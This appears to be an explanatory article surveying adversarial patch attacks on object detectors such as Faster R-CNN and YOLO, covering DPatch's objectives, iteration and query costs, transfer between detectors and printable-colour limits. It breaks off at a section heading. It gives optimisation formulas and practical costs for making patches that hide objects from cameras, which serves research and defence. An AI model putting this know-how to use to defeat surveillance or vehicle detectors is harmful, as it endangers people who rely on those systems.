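# Adversarial patch attacks on object detectors: query cost, placement sensitivity and visibility to human observers

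## What is an adversarial patch, and how does DPatch attack a detector?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model err. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital image, or print it as a sticker or poster and place it in a camera's view. Older adversarial examples change every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. With a patch, the attacker changes only one area but can change it by any amount, so most patches are plainly visible, usually as a square of irregular, noisy colour.

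The first adversarial patches, from 2017, worked against image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. The next targets were object detectors, which find each object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars rely on them. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) reported that a patch no larger than 40 by 40 pixels could make two leading detectors miss nearly everything in view, wherever in the picture it was placed. Later experiments have re-examined that claim. What a patch can do outside a benchmark depends on how much computation and how many trial images it takes to make, where it has to be placed, and whether people or software notice it.

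### Boxes, confidence and mAP

Given a street photograph with two bicycles and a car, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It might return two car boxes that almost completely overlap, with scores of 0.97 and 0.81, and three bicycle boxes: one on the first bicycle at 0.95, one on a pram at 0.80 and one on the second bicycle at 0.60.

Evaluators judge a box by comparing it with the one a human annotator drew. They measure intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels further right, they share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. On Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with twenty object classes, a box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU exceeds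 0.5.

The duplicate car box would count as an error under the same rules. Most detectors therefore end with non-maximum suppression, a step that starts from the most confident box, deletes the weaker boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next most confident box that remains. Here it removes the 0.81 box.

Average precision (AP) then scores each class over the ranked list. After the first bicycle box, the only detection so far is right (precision 1) and the detector has found half of the bicycles (recall 0.5). After the third box, two of the three detections are right (precision ⅔) and recall is 1. The VOC 2007 rule averages precision over eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, using the best precision available at each level or higher. Six levels give 1 and five give ⅔, so AP for bicycles is (6 + 5 × ⅔) / 11, or 0.85. AP for cars is 1. Mean average precision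 (mAP) is the average over the classes, here 0.92. Papers usually multiply mAP by 100, and they pool all the test pictures before scoring.

A patch can lower this number in two ways. If it makes the detector miss the second bicycle, AP for bicycles falls to 6/11, or 0.55. If it instead makes the detector report a false bicycle at 0.99 confidence, every real bicycle moves down the ranking and AP falls to 0.50.

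Comparing mAP figures across papers takes some care because the scoring rules vary. The newer COCO benchmark uses a much stricter test, averaging AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and recent patch studies such as *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) follow it. mAP also depends on the confidence cut-off for discarding weak boxes. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) measured one unattacked detector at 55.4 mAP when they kept every box above 0.001 confidence, and at 40.9 when they kept only boxes above 0.5.

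### Three families of detector

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. In the first, convolutional layers scan the picture with small learned filters to produce a coarse grid of features. A small network then slides over this grid and, at each position, scores how likely each of nine reference boxes, called anchors, is to contain an object of any kind. The anchors differ in size and shape. In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues (2015) give a total of roughly 20,000 anchors for a picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels (60 × 40 positions with nine boxes each). Non-maximum suppression reduces these to about 2,000 proposals, and at test time at most 300 go on to the second stage, which assigns a class and refines the box. Each proposal score depends on a limited part of the picture, its receptive field, which was effectively 171 or 228 pixels across in the two versions they built.

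YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", has no separate proposal stage. The original model, from Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, divides the picture into 7 by 7 cells and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. Training pushes each box's confidence towards

$$\Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IoU},$$

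the probability that there is an object at all, times the fit of the box. At test time the model multiplies this by the probability of each class. Since the final score is a product, an attacker who drives any one factor close to zero makes the box disappear. Non-maximum suppression matters less than in Faster R-CNN, adding two or three points of mAP.

The third family, which includes DETR, uses neither anchors nor cells. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR two years after DPatch. DETR uses attention, an operation that lets every part of the picture influence every other part. It has a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, which are unrelated to an attacker's queries (images sent to a model). Each object query collects information from the whole picture and produces either one box with a class or the answer "no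 object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one of these outputs, so the model learns not to produce duplicates and needs no non-maximum suppression. Liu and colleagues used DPatch to attack only Faster R-CNN and YOLO.

### Why the classifier patch left detectors unharmed

DPatch grew out of a sticker that turned bananas into toasters. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. With their printed patch beside the banana, the label became "toaster" at 99%. They found the patch by solving

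$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t)\right)\right].$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* a training image, *t* a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size, and *l* a location. The operator *A* transforms the patch and pastes it into the image at that location, and ŷ is the class that the attacker wants. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over random images, transformations and locations. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, meaning that one pattern works on many pictures. Averaging over the other two is expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique that makes the pattern survive being moved, turned and resized. (Liu and colleagues reprint this formula but describe ŷ as the true label, which would make it a recipe for helping the classifier.)

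Brown and colleagues argued that the patch fools a classifier because each photograph has only one correct label, even if it shows several objects. The network therefore learns to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient than any real one. They said a detector would probably identify a toaster patch as a toaster and still detect the other objects correctly. Liu and colleagues showed a scene in which Faster R-CNN still recognised every object with the toaster patch in view.

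They blamed the number of targets. A classifier gives one answer, which one strong false signal can change. Faster R-CNN considers about 20,000 candidate regions, most of which do not touch the patch. It classifies only the few hundred it keeps as proposals, so 20,000 overstates the number of targets, but the argument holds because changing the prediction for the patch's own region does not affect the box around a bicycle across the street. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) gives the same explanation.

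Recent measurements support this. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) took ten existing patches, optimised against three older classifiers, and tested other models on images containing them. The accuracy of the classifier ResNet-18 fell from 76.08% to 29.78%, and that of VGG-16, which was not used to make the patches, fell from 78.30% to 46.45%. Faster R-CNN fell only from 36.88 to 33.62 mAP on COCO, and four YOLO versions from v8 to v11 lost between 3.0 and 4.4 points. The comparison includes no plain patch of the same size, so some of this small loss may come from the patch covering objects. Kumar and Agarwal stress that the damage grows a great deal when image noise is added (Faster R-CNN drops to 20.89), but they give no detector scores for noise alone, so the patch's share of that drop is unknown.

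### DPatch's two objectives

To harm a detector, then, a patch has to affect boxes that lie elsewhere in the picture. Liu and colleagues tried to do this by attacking both things that a detector learns, the position of the boxes and their classes. They wrote down two objectives. The untargeted attack only has to make the detector fail:

$$\hat P_u = \arg\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L\left(A(x,s,P);\, \hat y, \hat B\right)\right]$$

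The targeted attack has to make it report one chosen class, at the patch, and nothing else:

$$\hat P_t = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[L\left(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t\right)\right]$$

*P* is the patch's grid of pixels, and *x* is a training image. The shift *s* sets the patch's position, and *A(x, s, P)* is the image with the patch pasted there. *L* is the detector's training loss, which grows as its predicted boxes and classes get further from the labels. In the untargeted formula, the labels are the true classes ŷ and true boxes B̂, and the attacker maximizes the loss. In the targeted formula, the labels are a class *y*ₜ chosen by the attacker and a box *B*ₜ that outlines the patch, and the attacker minimizes the loss.

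In one training step on the street photograph, the attacker starts with a 40-by-40 patch of random pixels and pastes it into the top left corner. The attacker then replaces the labels for the two bicycles and the car with a single false one, [0, 0, 40, 40, 15], so that the only labeled object is a box in that corner, 40 pixels wide and 40 tall, of class 15, "person". The detector processes the picture, and the attacker computes its loss against this label. The loss is high at first because the detector finds bicycles and a car in areas now labeled as background, and finds no person in the corner.

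In ordinary training, the next move would be to adjust the detector's weights. The attacker instead freezes the weights and traces the loss back through the network to the input, which gives the gradient, the direction in which a change to each pixel would alter the loss. Only the pixels of the patch then change:

$$P \leftarrow P - \alpha \, \nabla_P L\left(A(x,s,P);\, y_t, B_t\right)$$

where α sets the size of the step. One such update is an iteration. The attacker repeats it with other photographs, about 200,000 times in the main experiments, until the pattern pulls the detector's output towards the false labels on pictures in general. For the variant that should work anywhere, *s* is drawn afresh at each iteration.

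The published untargeted procedure differs slightly from the formula. Liu and colleagues again label the patch as the only object and set its class to 0, which belongs to none of the twenty classes, rather than pushing the detector away from the real labels. Lee and Kolter noticed that DPatch therefore needs an invented label for both targeted and untargeted attacks, and they think this weakens it. In YOLO a single cell is responsible for the patch, and that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector finds the patch, the loss is low, and it rises only a little if the detector also finds the bicycles. In Lee and Kolter's runs, the detector often reported the patch with high confidence and kept its other boxes.

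Liu and colleagues had contrary evidence. They counted where the regions of interest (the boxes that the detector treats as likely objects) fell in the picture. Without a patch, the regions were spread over the whole picture. With a patch in the top left corner, YOLO's regions gathered in the two grid cells that the patch occupied, and Faster R-CNN's shifted strongly towards that side. The two accounts concern different versions of YOLO, and both may be correct for their own patches.

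### The 2018 results

The tests used Pascal VOC 2007, a version of YOLO with a 10 by 10 grid, and Faster R-CNN built on the ResNet-101 network.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | YOLO (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted, made on the same detector | 2.90 | 0.00 as printed; about 3.4 from the class scores |
| Targeted, made on the same detector | 0.98 as printed; about 1.44 from the class scores | 1.85 |
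| Made on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Made on a detector trained with COCO | 28.00 | 24.34 |

DPatch reports in its abstract that the scores of both detectors fall below 1, which slightly overstates the attack's effect. The results table gives a mean of 0.00 for untargeted YOLO, but the twenty class scores beside it average about 3.4, the figure Lee and Kolter cite. Seven of those classes score 9.10, apparently because the scoring rule gives a class one eleventh of 100, or 9.09, when the detector's most confident box is correct but it finds fewer than a tenth of the objects. The detector had therefore almost stopped working. The mean printed for targeted Faster R-CNN is also too low, at 0.98 instead of about 1.44.

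A larger qualification is that the result depends on the target class. The headline figure of 0.98 mAP came from a 20-by-20-pixel patch that targeted the class "tv". A "cow" patch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP further, to 0.38, but after the same training a "bike" patch lowered it only to 24.72 and a "boat" patch only to 33.50. Liu and colleagues advise attackers to choose an efficient class, and "tv" is one. They also report that larger patches worked slightly better, and they base their claim about position on the finding that random placement made no difference.

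Lee and Kolter found a more serious flaw in the method. DPatch's training doesn't keep pixels within the brightness range of a real image, so the finished patch can contain values that no screen or printer could show and no image file would normally store. In their reimplementation, DPatch cut YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4 to 9.21 with unrestricted pixels, but only to 39.6 with valid colours. The second test also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, so the colour limit does not account for the whole difference, but the restricted patch did only marginally better than a random image. The 2018 figures are best read as results for an attacker who can feed arbitrary numbers into a detector.

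### What the attacker has access to

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires the detector's architecture and weights. Sharma and colleagues call such an attack white-box, and an attack without access to the model's internals black-box. Black-box attacks on detectors take two forms, which need very different numbers of queries. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends images to the detector and adjusts the patch based on the boxes and confidence scores it returns; each image sent is one query. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses this kind of attack, on the grounds that many real detectors expose only scores. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the patch on their own model and then uses it against a different one, which may require no queries. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the standard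 American taxonomy of such attacks, gives transferability its own heading, separate from white-box and black-box evasion.

By these definitions, DPatch is a white-box attack, although Liu and colleagues call it black-box. They then tested the resulting patches on other detectors. White-box optimisation remains common in research. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used it to build a large set of test patches, though its losses typically act on the detector's object or class confidence, whereas DPatch used an invented box. DPatch is still used as a baseline. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) ran it against YOLOv3 using ART, a software library of attacks.

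The case for calling DPatch black-box therefore rests on how well its patches transfer between detectors. The 2018 results are surprisingly good, since one would expect a patch to work best on the model it was fitted to. A patch made on YOLO left Faster R-CNN at 1.72 mAP, lower than the 2.90 left by the untargeted patch made on Faster R-CNN itself. A patch made on Faster R-CNN left YOLO at 0.02 mAP, lower than either patch made on YOLO did. The missing colour limit may partly explain this, since extreme input values could disrupt almost any convolutional network. Both detectors were also trained on the same photographs. A patch made on a COCO-trained detector did less damage, though the loss was still large, leaving Faster R-CNN at 28.00 mAP and YOLO at 24.34.

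Newer studies of pedestrian detectors report mixed results on transfer between detector families. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time against YOLOv2, a close relative, but patches made on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time. Patches made on D-DETR, an attention-based detector, succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO models succeeded against D-DETR 16.19% to 61.90% of the time. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions, using a method designed for transfer. Patches can evidently transfer between families, but DPatch's near-perfect scores are a poor guide to how often they do, and an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture cannot count on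 it.

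## Why does making a patch take so many iterations?

Liu and colleagues trained each DPatch for about 200,000 iterations, although they had the detector's gradients and so knew at every step which way to change each pixel. An attacker without gradients must first estimate that direction from the detector's outputs. They needed so many iterations partly because of their choice of loss. A year later, a more direct loss reduced YOLOv3's mAP to about 0 in 5,000 iterations. The other reason is that an attacker needs a patch to suppress many boxes at once, work on new pictures, keep working when it moves or turns, and contain only colours that a printer can produce.

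### DPatch's training curve

The mAP of Faster R-CNN fell fastest during the first 40,000 iterations. With "tv" as the target class, it then fell more and more slowly until it levelled off, after about 180,000 iterations according to the paper's text or about 200,000 according to the caption of its plot. More than three quarters of the iterations before it levelled off therefore came during the slower decline.

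After the same 200,000 iterations, DPatch's "bike" and "boat" patches were far weaker than its "cow" and "tv" patches. For "bike", the class part of the loss fell to almost zero within about 100,000 iterations, so the detector was reporting bikes as intended. The box part was still fairly high after 200,000 because the detector could not locate the patch accurately. The box part fell more easily for "tv".

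Liu and colleagues counted the bike attack as a success and saw no need to train the patch further because the detector's output was already wrong. But the detector kept a third of its original 75.10 mAP. An unlucky starting pattern probably doesn't explain this, because another bike patch, trained at random positions, ended at a similar score of 25.51. The figure of 200,000 iterations therefore depends heavily on the false label the attacker picks.

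### A more direct loss

Lee and Kolter dropped the false label. They kept the true classes and boxes and changed the patch so that the detector's loss on them rose, as DPatch's untargeted formula prescribes. In the notation used above, with *t* for a random transformation that includes the patch's position, their update is

$$P \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(P + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_P L\left(A(x,t,P);\, \hat y, \hat B\right)\right)\right).$$

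The plus sign makes the loss increase. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so every colour value in the patch moves up or down by the same amount α. The clip operation then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

They compared this method with their own version of DPatch on YOLOv3 and COCO, using 416 by 416 pixel images. The first comparison left out the clipping and fixed a 120 by 120 pixel patch in the top left corner. The direct loss reduced the detector to about 0 mAP within 5,000 iterations, whereas DPatch levelled off near 3 mAP after 50,000. Lowering the learning rate or decaying it faster did not help DPatch. These figures come from small checks during training, and DPatch did worse on the full validation set.

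For the second comparison Lee and Kolter clipped both patches to valid colours and varied them at random. The patch could appear anywhere in the picture, at 80 to 120 pixels across, with its brightness multiplied by 0.4 to 1.6. They also rotated it by up to 10 degrees in the plane of the picture and tilted it by up to 5. On the complete validation set, with a confidence cut-off of 0.001, the mAP scores were:

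| Patch | Unrestricted pixels, fixed corner | Valid colours, random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 9.21 | 39.6 |
| Direct loss | 0.25 | 13.8 |

With valid colours, Lee and Kolter's attack lowers YOLOv3 from 40.9 mAP to 7.2 at the stricter cut-off of 0.5, while DPatch lowers it to 26.8. Their conclusion reports a fall from 55.4 mAP to single digits, but 55.4 is the unattacked score at the looser cut-off, where the attack with valid colours does not reach single digits. Their attack is much stronger than DPatch at either cut-off.

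They attribute the difference to the patch's own grid cell, which dominates DPatch's loss. The direct loss includes every cell that overlaps a real object's box, and it rises most when the detector misses all the objects. Each iteration therefore provides information about the boxes the attacker wants to remove.

The two attacks differ in more than their loss, however. Lee and Kolter report that DPatch updates the patch using the plain gradient, while their attack uses the gradient's sign. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that taking the sign makes attacks on classifiers much stronger, so this difference may account for some of the speed of Lee and Kolter's attack. Even so, DPatch stopped improving at a worse score, and more iterations would not have closed the gap. DPatch needs so many iterations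 largely because of how Liu and colleagues posed the problem, so 200,000 is a poor estimate of what patches in general require.

### Many boxes and many local optima

Even with a good loss, an attacker has to lower the scores of all the boxes that overlap an object together to hide it. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) explains that hundreds or thousands of a detector's candidate boxes can overlap a single object. If a patch lowers only the best box's score, non-maximum suppression keeps the next best, and the detector still reports the object. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes the same difficulty in Faster R-CNN, where an attack on some of the proposals can fail because the detector picks a new set at the next iteration. Its attack therefore targets a dense set of proposals.

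The choice of loss affects how many iterations a patch needs. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) minimises the highest product of object score and class score in each picture. The gradient of a maximum depends only on the top-scoring box, so once that box's score falls below another's, the next iteration has to start on the new top box. Neighbouring boxes share features, so their scores tend to fall together, which reduces the problem. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) averages the object scores of all detections instead, so every box with a positive score influences every update.

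The loss is also highly non-convex, with many local optima, so an attacker who follows the gradient may end up at one far from the best. To reduce this risk, Lee and Kolter started from five random patterns and kept the best result. Each run lasted 300,000 iterations, so one finished patch could take 1.5 million.

Restarts may not help much. Pavlitskaya and colleagues ran the same attack on YOLOv3 ten times with different random seeds, and the success rate varied by at most 3.75%. They define success as the share of objects that disappear, compared with a plain white patch in the same place. Starting from black, white, grey or either of two kinds of noise made no clear difference to the patch's final strength, although patches that started from normally distributed noise converged faster.

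### One patch for one picture, or for all of them

A patch for a single known picture takes far fewer iterations to make than a universal one. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) made both kinds against YOLOv2 to hide every object of one chosen class. They allowed up to 250 iterations for a single picture and stopped early if the detector no longer found the class.

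For a universal patch they went through the training pictures one at a time, made 10 updates on each, and repeated the whole pass 100 times. With *n* training pictures this comes to

$$100 \times 10 \times n = 1{,}000\,n$$

updates, or 200,000 for 200 pictures. That happens to equal DPatch's figure and is 800 times the cost of a single-picture patch. The training sets ranged from 36 pictures for "sheep" to 643 for "person", so the cost ran from 36,000 to 643,000 updates per class.

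The extra updates are needed because an update that hides a sheep in one photograph may undo part of the pattern that hid a sheep in another. The attacker has to cycle through the set until the updates converge on a compromise. But a universal patch only has to be made once. Separate patches for *m* pictures take up to 250*m* updates, so the universal patch takes fewer when *m* exceeds 4*n*, which is 800 pictures in the example. In Saha and colleagues' tests, both kinds lowered mAP by about 21 points. An attacker who wants to fool a live camera has little choice but to use a universal patch, because the pictures do not exist yet when the patch is printed.

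Even for one picture, the number of iterations depends on the attack's goal. Saha and colleagues used 250 iterations to lower the score of the correct class, but 2,000 per picture to attack YOLO's general object score or to make the detector give every object a false class.

### Random transformations and noisy gradients

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT because ordinary adversarial images often stopped working after a small change of angle or lighting. The attacker cannot compute an exact average over every position, size, angle and brightness, so each iteration draws *n* random cases and estimates the gradient from them:

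$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_P L\left(A(x_i,t_i,P);\, \hat y_i, \hat B_i\right).$$

Current attacks still put the patch on new training images with new transformations at each iteration, as *Dynamic Deception* (2026) does. A change that helps when the patch tilts left may hurt when it tilts right, so successive estimates of how to change the pattern conflict, and the patch improves unevenly.

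Sitawarin and colleagues give a formula for how much this slows an attack. If the loss is smooth and convex, the error that remains after *T* iterations is of the order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where σ² is a bound on the variance of the gradient estimates. Without noise, only the first term is left, and ten times as many iterations reduce the error to a tenth. With noise, the second term eventually dominates, and the same improvement takes a hundred times as many iterations.

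Averaging over *n* independent random cases lowers the variance to σ²/*n*, and the second term becomes σ/√(*nT*), where *nT* is the total number of patched pictures that the detector has processed. A larger batch therefore reduces the number of iterations but increases the work in each one, which makes iteration counts from different papers hard to compare. Pavlitskaya and colleagues, for instance, trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training set) on 10,000 pictures. That is 5 million patched pictures, or about 333,000 iterations at the batch size of 15 that they used in their other runs.

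Detector losses are not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but experiments by Sitawarin and colleagues are consistent with it. They attacked classifiers, using faint changes to the whole image rather than a patch. The classifiers applied random transformations to every input as a defence, which gives the attacker the same noisy gradients as EOT. Ten iterations are normally enough against a classifier without this defence, but their best attack on the randomised one needed more than 1,000 before it levelled off.

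Improved techniques restored much of the attack's lost effectiveness. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a standard EOT attack lowered the randomised classifier's accuracy only from 89.04% to 70.79%. With a less noisy loss, a change to how gradients pass back through the network, and an optimiser that combines several running averages of past gradients, accuracy fell to 6.34%. The optimiser accounted for much of this improvement, since it lowered accuracy to 23% even with the standard loss.

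Applying the transformations also takes computing time. Athalye and colleagues optimised patterns for the surface of three-dimensional objects and had to render the object for each pose. They averaged over 40 poses per iteration and, to save time, reused up to 32 of them from the previous iteration. Moving a flat patch around a photograph takes far less computation. In Pavlitskaya and colleagues' runs, training took 36 hours with random positions and 31 hours with a fixed position on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card. The runs had the same number of epochs, so the five-hour difference does not include any extra training needed because random positions converge more slowly. The fixed patch converged quickly but was of little use elsewhere in the picture. Choosing a separate random position for each picture in a batch made the loss fall more smoothly, as one would expect from averaging.

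### Keeping to printable colours

Without clipping, an attacker could turn a mediocre patch into a strong one by increasing its contrast. The first layer of a convolutional network multiplies pixel values by fixed weights and adds them up, so a pattern with ten times the contrast produces ten times the response there. Clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and with Lee and Kolter's starting step of 0.1, a value can cross that range in ten updates. After that, the attacker can improve the patch only by finding a better arrangement of colours.

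Patches meant for print must meet further constraints. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* adds penalties for invalid colours and fine, high-frequency detail to the attack's loss. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A smoother pattern may be less effective, so the optimiser has to balance such penalties against the strength of the attack. The driving study also uses two detectors in its optimisation, which adds work to each iteration.

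Lee and Kolter's two comparisons show roughly which demands add the most iterations. Their unclipped patch needed only 5,000, even though it was universal, its loss was just as non-convex, and it had to suppress every box in the picture. With valid colours and random transformations, the detector still scored 13.8 mAP after 300,000 iterations. With a good loss, most of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to come from making a patch that could exist as an object and that works from more than one position. This conclusion is approximate because unlimited pixel values probably also made the many boxes easier to suppress. Lee and Kolter also did not test colour limits and transformations separately.

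### Costs and savings in recent work

A single attacker now needs only modest computing time to make a patch. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* reports that training one patch against YOLOv10 took about 3.5 hours, running 150 epochs on a small set of pedestrian photographs with an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. *Dynamic Deception* uses the YOLOv5 family partly because its low memory requirements keep training feasible on consumer hardware. Training time matters more to researchers and defenders, who need many patches. At 3.5 hours each, a hundred patches would occupy the same card for about two weeks. The YOLOv10 study lists training time as a limit on its experiments and describes it as unlikely to ease soon.

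Incremental Patch Generation (IPG), a method by Lee, Na and colleagues, is meant to make patches in bulk faster. They attacked a YOLOv5 model with patches of 64 by 64 pixels, also on an RTX 4090. The usual method, which used all 23,453 pictures in every epoch, took 49.40 hours to make one patch. IPG trains on a random subset of about 550 pictures for 200 epochs and saves the resulting patch. It then draws a new subset, resets the learning rate and continues from the same patch. This produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or one every 4.5 hours, which is about eleven times as fast as the usual method. With subsets of 250 pictures, each patch took 2.1 hours.

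IPG's patches were weaker, with an average success rate (the share of objects that the detector misses) of 0.600 with 550 pictures and 0.579 with 250, compared with 0.669 for the ordinary patch. Lee and colleagues call this comparable performance, but the scale is misleading because the detector misses many objects anyway. In another test in the same paper, random noise alone scored 0.525. If that level applies here, IPG lost about half of what optimisation adds over noise. The elevenfold saving is an average over a series in which each patch builds on the last. The paper gives no separate score for the first patch, so the saving does not show that a single strong patch could be made in 4.5 hours.

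An older idea is to reuse existing patches. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained 375 patches against YOLOv7 and applied principal component analysis, which finds a small set of basic patterns whose weighted sums approximate the originals. The trained patches lowered mAP from 73 to 46 on average, while plain grey squares of the same size did not lower it. Copies built from eight basic patterns lowered it to 58, more than half of the full effect, and copies built from 256 lowered it to 51. Effective patches evidently share many features, which an optimiser that starts from random noise has to find again every time.

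A weighted sum takes almost no time to compute, but these copies came from patches already trained for 100 or more epochs. Bayer and colleagues suggest using such sums as starting points for new patches, but they do not measure how many iterations this would save. *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024) extends the analysis to other detectors, datasets and ways of finding the shared patterns. The YOLOv10 study concludes that a much longer series of patches would be practical only if the optimiser had fewer values to adjust.

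The many iterations slow defenders the most, because adversarial training (training a detector on attacked pictures) needs new patches throughout. Saha and colleagues tried this in 2019 with 2,000 iterations per patch. The training took almost six days and produced a detector that was worse than the original on both clean and attacked pictures. *PBCAT* (2025), a newer method of adversarial training with patches, is considerably faster. It takes only slightly longer than an earlier method for detectors, which took 26 to 34 hours depending on the model. Most of the extra time goes into choosing where to put the patches, which still runs on the CPU instead of the graphics card.

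## How many queries does an attacker need without the model's gradients?

Published query counts for score-based attacks on detectors range from about a hundred to more than a hundred thousand. Papers count queries differently, so the actual number for some attacks may be in the millions. Most of the spread comes from how many parameters the attacker has to adjust and whether the patch must work on one image or on all images.

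### Estimating a gradient from scores

The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to test one colour value at a time. The attacker raises the value slightly and queries the detector, lowers it slightly and queries again, then divides the difference in score by the difference in colour value. A colour patch of 40 by 40 pixels has 40 × 40 × 3 = 4,800 values, so estimating one full gradient takes 9,600 queries. DPatch's 200,000 iterations would therefore take 1.92 billion queries, even with one picture per iteration.

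Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used a cheaper estimator called natural evolution strategies (NES), which changes every value at once. Applied to a patch *P*, it works as follows. The attacker draws *n* patterns of random noise, adds each pattern *u*ᵢ to the patch, subtracts it from the patch, queries both versions and computes

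$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F(P+\sigma u_i) - F(P-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i.$$

Here *F* is the score the attacker wants to lower, and σ is the strength of the noise. For weak noise, the difference in the brackets is close to 2σ times the slope of the score in the direction of *u*ᵢ, so each pattern is weighted by how steeply the score rises along it. Averaging many patterns cancels their random parts and leaves the true gradient. The attacker then moves the patch in the opposite direction to ĝ, as a white-box attacker would with the real gradient.

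One estimate costs 2*n* queries, and the attacker is free to choose *n*. The catch is that a small *n* gives a poor estimate when there are many values to adjust. With *d* values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}},$$

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that the two directions are unrelated. With 50 patterns, or 100 queries, the cosine is about 0.10 for the 4,800 values of the small patch. A step in that direction still lowers the score a little on average, so the attack makes progress, but slowly. If 120 numbers were enough to describe the patch, the same 100 queries would give a cosine of 0.54, and a complete gradient, measured one number at a time, would take 240 queries instead of 9,600.

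### Why detectors cost more than classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues used NES to make faint changes across whole photographs so that a classifier would give each one a chosen false label. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. They estimated that earlier gradient-estimation methods needed 100 to 1,000 times as many queries.

Detectors are harder to attack without gradients. One reason, according to *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is that when an attack suppresses the best box, non-maximum suppression lets a neighbour take its place. A white-box attacker can see the weaker boxes and lower their scores at the same time, but a black-box attacker learns of each one only when it appears in the output.

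The other reason is the number of possible boxes. Two corner pixels define a box, so a picture of *d* pixels contains on the order of *d*² boxes, while Liang and colleagues put the complexity of classification at the order of *d*. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because detectors score far fewer candidates. Faster R-CNN, for example, scores about 20,000 anchors. Each query to a detector also reveals less, since many detectors return only the top class and its score for each box they keep.

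Liang and colleagues used random search instead of estimating a gradient. Their attack picks a random square in a part of the picture where the detector finds objects, adds a faint change to one half of the square and the opposite change to the other half, and keeps the result if it weakens the detections. Early in the search, it changes four squares per query to save time. No colour value may change by more than 5% of the full range, so the result is a faint disturbance around the objects, not strictly a patch, and the query counts are only a rough guide to what a patch attack would need.

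The experiments used the first 100 pictures of COCO's validation set and allowed about 4,000 queries per picture. The comparison methods were adapted versions of NES and Square Attack, a random search designed for classifiers. ATSS and FCOS are two other convolutional detectors. The scores are mAP by the strict COCO rule.

| Detector | No attack | NES | Square Attack | Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack | Average queries of the last |
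|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51 | 49 | 28 | 21 | 3,331 |
| ATSS | 54 | 52 | 23 | 20 | 3,500 |
| YOLOv3 | 45 | 41 | 25 | 24 | 2,949 |
| FCOS | 54 | 53 | 21 | 23 | 3,395 |

NES hardly worked, as expected with only 4,000 queries for hundreds of thousands of colour values. The averages in the last column are close to the cap, so many runs probably reached it, and the detectors still kept between 37% and 53% of their original scores. Hiding every object would have taken more queries than these averages.

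### Searching over fewer numbers

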